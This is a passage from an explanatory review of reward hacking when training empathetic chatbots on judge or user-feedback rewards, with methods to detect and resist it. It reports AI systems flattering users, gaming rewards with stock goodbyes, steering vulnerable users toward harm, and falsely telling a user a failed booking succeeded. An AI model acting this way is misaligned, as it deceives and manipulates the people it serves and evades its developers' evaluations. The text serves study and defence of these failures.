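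The model that RL starts from may matter as much as any of these. At Stanford, RL with the judge began from a general-purpose assistant, whose replies beat real ones 36.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned their policy on real messages, which brought it to .49 on chat before RL began. A policy that already writes like a user produces fewer long, assistant-like replies for a judge to reward by mistake. A fair test would start the capped reward and the full likelihood method from the same fine-tuned model, and have people compare both with real users.

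## Users' reactions as the reward

Nearly all the psychologists, annotators and judge models in these experiments scored replies addressed to somebody else. Some developers now train on the reactions of the person who receives the reply, who might calm down, tap a heart or close the chat. They then don't need an outsider to infer how the user feels, but the user becomes the evaluator, so a policy can learn to exploit the user.

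### A simulated user with a mood

Real reactions require a product with many users, so researchers at the company Tencent simulated them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, had the language model DeepSeek-V3 play people in 500 training scenarios. Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting praise for something specific they did. Every training conversation follows a loop:

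1. The policy replies to the simulated user's message.
2. The simulated user reasons about how the reply made them feel, and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
3. The simulated user answers in keeping with the new mood, the persona and the goal.
4. The loop repeats until the user has what they wanted, the score drops to zero, or the conversation reaches its maximum length.

The last score determines the reward for the whole conversation:

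reward = final emotion score / 100

Unlike the averaged score in Sword Health's multi-turn training, this gives little credit for a phrase that pleases the user once but tires them by the end.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Before training, it scored 13.3 out of 100 on the Sentient Benchmark, which puts the same kind of simulated user in new scenarios, and 76% of its conversations ended with an emotion score below 10. The best trained version, which reasons in writing before each reply, scored 79.2, close to GPT-4o's 79.9. Only 9% of its conversations ended with an emotion score below 10, and its maths score barely changed.

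DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the benchmark was not a held-out evaluator. In casual chats, which training did not include, the policy scored 62.1 and GPT-4o scored 80.9. Some of the apparent equality with GPT-4o may reflect practice with one kind of scenario. A judge with separate criteria found improvement in five skills, including insight into the person's main concern, which suggests that the gain was partly real. Wang, Ma and colleagues showed that longer replies did not explain the gain. Other exploits are possible, and adversarial tests of RLVER check for them.

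### Harder users, worse training

Simulated users can be too compliant, as psychologists found with MindEval's patients. The obvious correction is to make them more resistant. The RLVER researchers built a reserved simulated user, which hides its intention and responds well only to replies that address that intention. It reacted positively to 33% of a fixed set of supportive replies, compared with 52% for the ordinary simulated user. The researchers then trained policies with each simulated user and tested the policies on both.

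| Policy | Simulated user in training | Score with ordinary users | Score with reserved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before replying | Ordinary | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Reasons before replying | Reserved | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Replies directly | Ordinary | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Replies directly | Reserved | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the reserved user gave worse results in every comparison, even when the test also used reserved users. This is probably because a weak policy seldom pleased the reserved user, so training had few successes to reinforce. The policy that replied directly ended up only slightly above the untrained model's 13.3.

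These results also suggest that the policy didn't merely learn to please someone undemanding, since what it learned from the ordinary user carried over to a stricter one. But DeepSeek-V3 plays both users, so a reply that appeals to some quirk of that model could score well with either.

The policies' habits give some reason to doubt this reward. During training, praise and expressions of empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. The researchers describe advice as a low-effort shortcut that their reward discouraged. Yet 58 of the 500 simulated users wanted practical advice, and another 126 wanted an analysis of what had gone wrong or why other people had acted as they did. The researchers also say that the ordinary simulated user may respond well to general encouragement that doesn't address the user's goal. A policy could therefore give no advice to a user who wanted it and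 still get a decent score.

### What "verifiable" means

RLVER stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". In maths, a verifiable reward comes from comparing the policy's answer with the correct one. Wang, Ma and colleagues apply the word to rewards based on a simulated user's mood. The simulated user derives each change in mood from the persona, the goals and the conversation, and writes down the reasoning. A developer can therefore read why the score changed, which isn't possible with a conventional reward model.

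Readers can use the explanation to check whether the score fits the simulated user's reasoning, but not whether the feeling is right, because DeepSeek-V3 is simulating the mood of a person who doesn't exist. For training, it matters more whether real people would react the same way. The researchers cite evidence that the emotion score correlates strongly with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established psychological questionnaire. That is encouraging, but the correlation may not hold for the replies that the policy learns to write.

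Even a perfectly realistic simulated user can reward the wrong thing. In 66 of the training scenarios, the user wants the other person to agree that the user is not at fault, and in 57 the user wants praise. Suppose the exhausted user has quarrelled with their sister about the nights at the hospital and wants to hear that the sister is to blame. Agreeing might raise the score from 50 to 75, while asking how the sister saw the quarrel might lower it to 40. Both reactions are believable, but if the developer wants the siblings to share the nights, raising this score is the wrong goal.

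Another 66 simulated users want help reflecting on their own part in what happened, so the policy does learn to challenge people who would welcome it.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta had enough real users to train a model on their reactions. People who chat with its assistant, Meta AI, can react to a message with a heart, and they do so for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a million examples from these chats, including 100,000 with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict the probability that a message would get a heart.

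Before using this reward model for training, the researchers tested it on ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of which they had optimised directly for hearts. The reward model's average score for each version correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts from real users. The researchers had also made sure that the reward model had little preference for long messages.

They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, varying only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

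| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The policy with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it answered each time with a new farewell. In another example, a user had just greeted the assistant, and it replied "It was nice chatting with you" and wished them a wonderful day. The policies trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

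Han and colleagues found that people generally send a heart at the end of a conversation, and that a message containing "bye" is twice as likely as an average message to get one. The natural explanation is that the end of a good conversation prompts both the goodbye and the heart. The reward model captures only that the two occur together. The policy can produce a goodbye at any point, but that doesn't make the conversation good. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a causal Goodhart failure.

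The goodbyes are the most visible exploit, but they can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. Even if each extra goodbye had doubled the chance of a heart, hearts would have increased by only about 2%, and Meta measured an increase of 28%. The rest probably came from tone. The researchers noticed that replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

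Whether the cheerful tone is also an exploit depends on what hearts are supposed to measure. Users did send more of them, so the reward model correctly predicted what they like. The helpfulness score fell by 16%, but that score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, and Han and colleagues began this work because they doubt that those preferences match users'. Some of the other flaws are less open to argument. The hearts reward model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart to an assistant that refuses their request.

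### The GPT-4o update

Meta used the heaviest weight on hearts in an experiment, but OpenAI released a model with a related problem to all ChatGPT users. OpenAI finished rolling out the model, an update to GPT-4o, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

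The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A small change in weighting can reverse what training reinforces. OpenAI did not disclose its weights, but suppose the primary reward puts a frank reply 1 point ahead of an agreeable one, and the thumbs reward puts the agreeable reply 2 points ahead. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.4, the frank reply still scores 0.2 points higher overall. If the weight is 0.6, the agreeable reply scores 0.2 points higher, and each update makes flattery a little more likely. The case doesn't prove that thumbs data alone would have caused the problem, because OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment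 and did not estimate how much each change contributed.

Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and got good results on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. Other evaluations of the model's behaviour also looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

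An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who is told that quitting their job is a brave idea can give a thumbs-up within seconds, but the consequences come later and the rating doesn't reflect them.

### Why approval favours flattery

OpenAI's users behaved much as people do in experiments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when the users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. According to the news site The Decoder, participants still consistently preferred such models.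 The effect persisted when the model used a neutral tone and when participants were told that the reply came from an AI.

These findings suggest that collecting more ratings won't fix the reward. If a flattering reply misleads most users in the same direction, the average of a million ratings will be precise but wrong. Users would also struggle to correct for flattery they don't notice, and readers of supportive replies have missed many of the endorsements that clinically trained raters marked.

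*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed a model flattering them, felt manipulated and then used it only for practical tasks. Low ratings from these users could correct the reward. But they probably rate fewer conversational replies once they stop having conversations with the model, so the ratings may increasingly come from users who enjoy flattery.

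### Singling out susceptible users

Some people are more easily won over by a bad reply than others, and a policy that detects this can treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A language model rated each reply from the user's perspective, and the researchers repeatedly trained the policy on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They started with Llama-3-8B, whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their scenarios.

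In one set of scenarios, a person tells a chatbot therapist that they want to return to a harmful habit. Most of the simulated users approved of sensible advice, but a minority, whose background suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, approved of encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the trained model encouraged these users in the habit and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

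The rarity of susceptible users offers little protection. Suppose encouragement raises the reward by 1 point with the 2% of users who are susceptible and lowers it by 1 point with everyone else. Encouraging everybody changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while encouraging only the susceptible users changes it by +0.02. That average gain is tiny, but training works on individual conversations, and in a conversation with a susceptible user the harmful reply has the full 1-point advantage. With fewer such users, the policy gets fewer chances to learn the behaviour, but the advantage in each of those conversations is just as large.

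The researchers tried to prevent the behaviour in two ways. Adding ordinary safety data hardly helped, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model worked better in some scenarios but had a side effect in others. In one of these, where a booking tool fails and the user can't see the error, the policy had learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk the user out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as deception.

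Standard tests did little to reveal the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. An average over ordinary prompts will miss behaviour that depends on who is asking. Reading the model's written reasoning was not a reliable way to detect the problem either, since the model nearly always justified the harmful replies as good for the user.

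Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed some of them to approve of harmful replies. The experiments therefore show what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are or how they would rate a real chatbot. The researchers reasonably reply that very few would be enough to produce the harmful behaviour.

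*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that current models can already use a person's vulnerability against them without being trained on user feedback. The study gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option that the model would not otherwise recommend, such as a voucher worth less than the refund. Each customer disclosed a vulnerability or, in a matched message, its opposite. Twelve models used distress or lack of money as an argument for the option they were told to promote. Across the nine open models, disclosing distress raised the rate of such arguments by 6.7 percentage points more than saying that one felt calm, and disclosing financial strain raised it by 10.4 points more than saying that money was no issue. GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed the instruction.

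The motive in this study came from an instruction, so the study doesn't replicate the one by Williams and colleagues. But it makes their result more plausible for newer models, because most of the models tested acted on the motive without special training, and a reward for users' approval could supply a similar one.

### Warmth training without a reward

Some of the harm people associate with approval-seeking may come from warmth itself. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had language models' replies from real conversations with people rewritten in a warmer style, with the content meant to stay the same. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and asked the models factual and medical questions.

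The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the originals. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, though these users may most need an accurate answer. It was 11 points when users stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is probably London. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) likewise reports that emotional context makes models more sycophantic.

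The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, so they had not simply become less capable. Their replies were shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, accuracy mostly held steady or improved.

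The study used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward or evaluator, so its result shows a drawback of training for warmth rather than exploitation of an evaluator. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), notes that the trade-off appeared "even without explicit feedback or preference optimization". Merely instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

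A developer who rewards warmth could therefore lose accuracy even with an evaluator that measures warmth perfectly. This loss may be avoidable. The researchers suspect that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, and that models learn both habits. If so, training on examples that kindly contradict a sad person might teach models to be warm without this reluctance, though the experiment did not test this.

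### What only the user can say

Despite these failures, users' reactions have a serious argument in their favor because they carry information about the user that even a careful expert's label does not contain. An expert who reads the suggestion to share out the nights can judge it sensible and kindly put, but only the exhausted user knows that the sister lives abroad and that three people have now suggested asking her.

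Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Listening to the Echo*, argue that policies can also exploit experts' criteria. A policy can repeat "I'm sorry to hear that. That must be really hard" and earn top marks on a rubric while the user loses interest. To prevent this, they simulate the user's reaction to each of several candidate replies. A judge then ranks the replies using those reactions and explains what went wrong with the worst one, and the policy learns from both the ranking and the explanation.

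The method produced modest gains on a benchmark scored from 1 to 5, raising one small model from 2.10 to 2.27 and another from 2.99 to 3.04. Ordinary RL left both models below their starting scores. But the reactions were again simulated, so these results can't show that real reactions contain the information the argument relies on.

Meta's data are closer to real evidence. New users of its assistant whose share of hearted replies was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that hearts reflect longer-term satisfaction, and they may be right. But people who were going to stay anyway may also be more likely to send hearts, and someone can keep returning to a chatbot because they depend on it. People also often choose a human's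 empathy over an AI's even when they rate the AI's higher, so a user who approves of a reply may still have preferred to hear it from a person.

OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means that something went wrong. Developers can read those conversations to find faults that no rubric lists, without training the policy to avoid every thumbs-down, which would also discourage justified refusals. A later reaction could reveal more than an immediate one, and after the GPT-4o update OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That might mean asking the exhausted user two weeks later whether anyone else has taken a night.

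## Detecting that the score no longer tracks quality

Developers need signs of trouble that they can check during training. Asking the exhausted user about their sleep two weeks later wouldn't help a developer decide when to stop a training run, because the run may be over by then.

### Two curves that part

The basic test uses a *held-out evaluator*, which is a benchmark, judge or group of people that never supplies the training reward. The developer saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and has each one respond to the same new prompts. The developer then plots the proxy score and the held-out grade for each checkpoint. Baldo and colleagues say the signal of reward hacking is that the held-out grade falls while the reward model's score keeps rising.

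The table gives an invented run, with held-out grades from 1 to 6.

| Step | Proxy score | Held-out grade | Replies with the most common opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 3.20 | 4% |
| 40 | 0.45 | 3.48 | 5% |
| 80 | 0.70 | 3.65 | 8% |
| 120 | 0.86 | 3.68 | 21% |
| 160 | 0.97 | 3.52 | 40% |
| 200 | 1.05 | 3.31 | 57% |

The proxy score and quality diverge after step 120. A developer who watched only the proxy score would release the policy from step 200, which has lost most of its gains in quality.

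Step 120 has the highest grade, but some of the differences may be noise. Suppose each grade has a standard error of 0.035. The difference between two grades then has a standard error of about 0.05, so chance could easily produce differences of up to 0.10. The drop of 0.16 after step 120 is larger than that, but the gain of 0.03 before it is not. A cautious rule is to take the earliest checkpoint that isn't clearly worse than the best one, which here is step 80. By step 120, the policy's most common opening has already started to spread.

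When a developer picks the checkpoint with the highest of several noisy grades, that grade also overstates the checkpoint's quality, as in best-of-n sampling. If all six checkpoints were equally good, the best grade would still be about 0.04 too high on average. The developer should therefore grade the chosen checkpoint again on new conversations.

Using the same prompts at every checkpoint removes a lot of noise. In the chatbot data that Landesberg analysed, 81% of the variation in reference scores was between prompts and 19% was between replies to the same prompt. A judge that ranks replies to one prompt badly may still be good enough for comparing averages over many prompts, and Landesberg accepts overall correlation as a check for that purpose. Having the judge compare two replies directly can detect smaller changes. GPT-5 gave both replies the same score in 3,662 pairs whose reference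 scores differed. When asked which reply was better, it nearly always chose one, and it was right about 78% of the time. A developer could have the judge compare each checkpoint's replies with those from before training.

### When the second evaluator has the same flaw

It is good evidence of a problem when the training and held-out scores diverge, but scores that rise together are only weak evidence that all is well, because the held-out evaluator is often another language model and may share the first one's biases. Suppose quality falls by 0.2 between two checkpoints, but the held-out judge also overrates ornate restatement, which adds 0.3 to its grades. Its grade then rises by 0.1, along with the training score. Something like this happened with gpt-oss-120b, whose grades kept rising as policies learned to avoid users' requests.

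To save money, Baldo and colleagues replaced MindEval's official models with GLM 5.2, which played the patients and graded the conversations. GLM 5.2 also wrote the penalties in their other training run. Because they relied on one model for all three tasks, they checked its grades by having two other models grade the same conversations. Between the best checkpoint and the last quarter of the reward-only run, the average grade fell by 0.30 with GLM 5.2, 0.26 with Kimi-K3 and 0.50 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

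The judges agree that quality fell but disagree on how much. Because GLM 5.2 played every patient, the extra judges can't rule out a problem specific to those simulated patients. A stronger check would also use a different patient model or have people play the patients.

### Length and entropy

Some warning signs can be spotted without a second evaluator. The simplest is reply length. When Zhang and colleagues tried WorldPM as the reward model for their chat companion, reply length rose sharply after about 3,000 training samples, which exposed the reward model's failure.

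An average can hide the start of a jump in reply length. If 95% of replies have 100 words and 5% have 2,000, the mean is 195 words and the median is still 100, so it helps to also track the share of replies that reach the maximum length. Quality can also fall without a jump in length. Language models that researchers fine-tuned to be warm wrote shorter replies than before, and more of their answers were wrong.

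Another signal is entropy, or how varied the policy's word choices are. A developer can calculate it from the probability p of each possible next token:

entropy = −(sum over tokens of p × log p)

With four equally likely tokens, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A policy that has settled on a formula chooses most of its words with little uncertainty, so its entropy is low.

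A fall in entropy is a reason to read some replies, but it doesn't prove exploitation, because a policy also explores and then settles when it is learning something useful. Entropy rose and then fell in the WorldPM run, and Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the stable run with their own judges. Only the WorldPM run combined this pattern with a sudden jump in reward and reply length.

### Counting habits across unrelated prompts

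Developers can identify the habit a policy has settled on by counting how often words like "Okay" and "galactic" appear in its replies, which length and entropy don't reveal. They need to count across many prompts because such habits are harmless in any one reply.

A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside several hundred unrelated prompts that training never uses.
2. At each checkpoint, sample one reply per prompt with the same settings.
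3. Count the replies that share an opening, a closing sentence or an unusual word, and list the patterns that have grown most since the start of training.
4. To find habits of meaning, such as praise without a reason, have a language model read high-scoring replies to different prompts and describe what they have in common. Discard any pattern that appears under only one prompt.
5. Have a judge mark each remaining pattern in all the set-aside replies, from both the current policy and the original one.
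6. Read examples of the patterns that have spread, and decide whether they make the replies worse.

The rule in step 4 comes from Baldo and colleagues, who gave a language model two replies to each of 16 prompts and required evidence from at least two prompts. This requirement is easy to meet by chance. If a harmless phrase appears in 5% of replies, as it did before training, it has about a 47% chance of appearing under at least two of the 16 prompts. The counts in step 5 are therefore needed to show which of the candidates found by this rule have become more common.

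Those counts contain errors too, because a judge may mark the same reply differently on a second reading. Baldo and colleagues averaged four readings and estimated the remaining uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the prompts.

Comparison with the original policy can also miss bad habits that were there before training. If the original policy opened half its replies with "I'm so sorry", that share may never grow. Replies from good human counsellors would be a better baseline where the developer has them.

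### Outliers inside the reward model

Counting finds only patterns that someone has thought to count or that a language model has noticed. Miao and colleagues instead examine the internals of a reward model they designed to discard irrelevant information. The model, InfoRM, compresses each reply into a short list of numbers (its code) and computes the reward from the code alone. In October 2025, they published an extended version of their work with a statistical test for replies with unusual codes.

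If X is a pair of replies, S their codes and Y the annotator's choice, the objective is to maximise:

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

I stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards codes that predict the choice. The other term penalises information about the replies that has no bearing on it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Since neither term is practical to compute exactly, training maximises a substitute:

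log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) − β × (KL for preferred + KL for rejected)

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry fit, and the rest consists of KL terms. The model draws each number in the code from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the reply. The KL terms measure how far these distributions are from a standard normal distribution, which would carry no information about the reply. With β at 0.1, moving the mean of one number from 0 to 1 adds a penalty of 0.05. The model learns to make this shift only if it improves the prediction of annotators' choices by more than the penalty.

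With Llama2-7B, policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter replies than those trained on a standard reward model. InfoRM could have kept the bias towards length, because length does help to predict many annotators' choices.

To detect exploitation, the researchers first compute the codes of replies from before RL. They record the mean μ of these codes and their covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary and vary together. For a new reply with code s, the squared *Mahalanobis distance* is:

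D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

D² measures a reply's distance from the mean relative to normal variation. Suppose a code has two unrelated numbers, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 0.1. A reply that differs from the mean by 1 on only the first number has a D² of 1, which is ordinary. If it instead differs by 1 on only the second number, D² is 100.

If the codes from before RL follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability p of a distance at least that large. For a code of two numbers, p = e^(−D²/2), so a D² of 1 has a p of 0.61, and any D² above 9.2 has a p below 0.01. The test works the same way for real codes, which have 128 or 256 numbers. Miao and colleagues flag replies with a p below a threshold such as 0.01, and call the flagged share the *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP). If the policy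 hasn't changed, MOP should be about 1% at a threshold of 0.01.

When a standard reward model supplied the training reward, MOP stayed low early in RL and then rose sharply. This happened with four language models on three datasets, and with one of the models on a wider set of 15. Stopping when MOP rose gave a better policy than finishing the run. It also beat a KL penalty in the two reported comparisons, both with Llama2-7B.

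These results are limited evidence about caring text. To check that the outliers were bad replies, the researchers had GPT-4 label replies as exploits if they were badly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. The labels did not cover flattery or stock phrases, so the experiments don't show whether the test would catch those. The test could easily miss the "Okay" habit, since each of those replies may look ordinary on its own. It could also flag a policy that has improved, if the new replies are good but unlike the policy's earlier ones.

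The test also requires an InfoRM model, even if the training reward comes from elsewhere, because outliers in a standard reward model's representation were scattered and did not reliably correspond to exploits. If InfoRM also supplies the reward, the detector is not independent of the score the policy is learning to raise.

### Live conversations

All of these checks can miss a problem if the policy only writes the next line of someone else's conversation. Zhang and colleagues first tested empathy this way. Human annotators wrote 15 rounds of dialogue, and the model under test wrote the next reply. They found that models could exploit the fixed history by copying its stylistic cues.

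A fixed history also hides the cumulative effect of a model's replies, because the earlier replies in the conversation aren't its own. An ornate restatement may look like a pleasant change after the test's 15 rounds of sensible conversation, but in a real conversation the exhausted user might already have received four others.

The researchers therefore built a live test in which three parts of the system have separate jobs:

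- The *Actor* plays the user. It knows its character and present circumstances, but not how the test scores replies.
- The *Director* sees the whole plot and the user's measured state. It can bring in memories and events, or tell the Actor to become more defensive.
- The *judge*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, looks for evidence that each reply helped or harmed the user, and fixed rules convert this evidence into points.

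In Tencent's RLVER, the same language model played the user and reported the user's mood. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model in both roles can make the conversation fit its own scoring. Their own system only partly separates the roles, because the Director receives the scores and can change the Actor's behaviour in response.

Points accumulate on three axes: how the user understands the situation, whether they feel emotionally supported, and whether they feel able to act. Each user starts with a deficit. A conversation succeeds if the replies have done enough useful work in total and have either pointed in the right direction on average or brought the user's deficit close to zero. The researchers describe the scoring in terms of energy and force, but the numbers still come from a language model's judgements.

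The test had 30 scenarios of 12 to 45 turns. The untrained base model failed all of them. The trained companion, Echo-N1, succeeded in 14 according to the paper's summary, but in 17 according to its case-by-case listing. Nine of the 13 failures in that listing ran to the 45-turn limit, and a test of a single reply can't reveal failures of this kind.

The live test also reversed a ranking. On fixed histories, the base model beat Doubao 1.5 Character, a commercial companion model, in 58.7% of comparisons. In live conversations, Doubao succeeded four times and the base model never did. That difference is weak evidence by itself, because equally good models would differ by that much about 11% of the time, but Doubao also averaged a higher score, 30 against 15.

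Plots of the conversations suggest that Echo-N1 tended to help users understand their situation while losing ground on emotional support, although it had beaten the base model in 79.9% of the fixed-history comparisons for empathy. Other charts in the same report show strong results in difficult emotional cases, so this weakness needs confirming.

The judge was not truly held out either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had graded the fixed test, written the candidate replies in the empathy judge's training data, and supplied the reference replies for RL. Echo-N1 may have learned to produce replies that Gemini rates highly in both tests. Gemini was also one of the six systems tested, and it ranked first. A panel of four judge models, including Gemini, rated the conversations separately and put all six systems in the same order.

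### Blind comparison by people

Human raters make different mistakes from judge models, so they can catch a flaw that all the judge models share. In a blind comparison, raters see two checkpoints' replies to the same conversation, in random order and without labels, and choose the better one. A win rate below 50% for the later checkpoint suggests that training has made the policy worse.

A collapse shows up quickly. The Stanford policies that had learned to please a judge lost all 100 comparisons with real human replies. Smaller differences need more judgements. If the win rate is w and the number of independent judgements is n, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

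w ± 1.96 × √(w × (1 − w) / n)

For a win rate of 57%, this gives:

| Judgements | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.7 points | 47% to 67% |
| 600 | ±4.0 points | 53% to 61% |

With 100 judgements, the apparent winner could be only as good as the other checkpoint, or even slightly worse. With 600, raters very probably do prefer it. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many judgements.

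A developer can also plan the sample in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with this kind of interval, the required number is about:

n = 1.96 / (true win rate − 0.5)²

That is about 200 judgements if the true win rate is 60%, and about 780 if it is 55%.

These figures assume independent judgements. If 60 raters make ten judgements each, a rater who dislikes long replies affects ten results. With a correlation of 0.05 between judgements by the same rater, the 600 judgements carry about as much information as 414 independent ones. The same problem arises when several judgements concern one prompt, which is why Landesberg resamples whole prompts when computing confidence intervals.

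Unreliable raters further increase the number of judgements needed, often by a lot. Suppose the later checkpoint is worse on 70% of prompts, but raters recognise the better reply only 70% of the time. The later checkpoint then wins 42% of comparisons instead of 30%. Its win rate is now 8 points below 50% rather than 20, so detecting the decline takes about six times as many judgements. Even trained psychiatrists agree poorly on empathy, so a developer should measure the raters' agreement in a small pilot before deciding on the sample size.

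Raters who compare single replies can't detect a habit such as the "Okay" opening. To catch it, each rater could read ten replies from each of two checkpoints, all to different conversations, and choose between the two sets.

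## Rewards built to be harder to exploit

A developer who detects exploitation can stop the run, but that also ends any real learning. Many developers therefore change how they calculate the reward so that the policy gains less from exploiting flaws in the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues tried several such changes, some of them on WorldPM, the reward model that had ruined one of their runs by scoring long replies higher.

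### Comparing each reply with a reference

A reward model that scores replies one at a time needs a consistent scale for something as vague as empathy. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave WorldPM a good reply to the same message, taken from their preference data, as a reference. The reward was WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the policy's reply was better. The policy began exploiting this reward after about 4,000 training samples, compared with about 3,000 for raw scores, and the reward rose more smoothly.

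The standard formula for this probability helps explain why the reference delayed the exploit without preventing it. Suppose the reference scores 2 and four replies of increasing length score 1, 3, 8 and 40. Their probabilities of beating the reference are 0.27, 0.73, 0.998 and almost exactly 1. The longest reply's lead over the next one shrinks from 32 points to about 0.002, but the order is the same, so the longest reply still gets the highest reward. An algorithm that divides advantages by the group's standard deviation can also magnify small leads once all the replies in a group are long.

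The difficulty of the reference also matters, because a policy that always or never beats it gets nearly equal rewards for its replies and has little to learn from. For the chat companion itself, Zhang and colleagues used replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro that had been graded 3 out of 5. They also dropped prompts on which the policy already won consistently.

### Counting only wins and losses

A binary reward takes the compression further by giving the policy 1 if the evaluator judges its reply better than the reference and 0 otherwise. In the example, the last three replies all get 1, so making a winning reply longer doesn't increase its reward. If every reply in the group wins, all the advantages are zero and the prompt no longer changes the policy. The cap on the humanlikeness reward for simulated users worked similarly.

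Zhang and colleagues found that WorldPM's length exploit appeared later with binary rewards than with probabilities. They suggest that binary rewards are also closer to what people can judge, since people readily say which of two replies is better but rarely how probable that is. However, a binary reward gives a reply that barely wins as much credit as an excellent one.

Under a binary reward, a policy gains nothing extra by pushing a trick to extremes, but it can still earn reward by using the trick. If 50 words of padding are enough to beat the reference, the policy will learn to add them. The humanlikeness reward in the same project was also binary, and with a general-purpose model as the judge, the policy still learned to write "you, you, you".

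### Multiplying instead of adding

When a reward has two parts, a policy can neglect one and make up for it with the other. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this with a product:

reward = reasoning quality × outcome

They seem to have used this formula to train their empathy judge rather than the companion. The judge also learned through RL. The outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Reasoning quality ranges from 0 to 1, depending on how many key reasoning steps the judge covered and whether it followed its instructions. The table uses invented scores to compare the product with a sum.

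| Judge's answer | Reasoning quality | Outcome | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right verdict | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Lucky guess | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Polished reasoning, wrong verdict | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

With a sum, polished reasoning that leads to the wrong verdict earns half as much as a sound answer. With the product, it earns nothing, and a lucky guess earns an eighth as much as a sound answer.

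When the researchers removed the reasoning term and rewarded only correct verdicts, the reward soon stopped rising and accuracy on held-out data then fell. They read the outputs and found that the model was relying on stylistic cues and that its logic was fragile. With the full product, accuracy kept improving.

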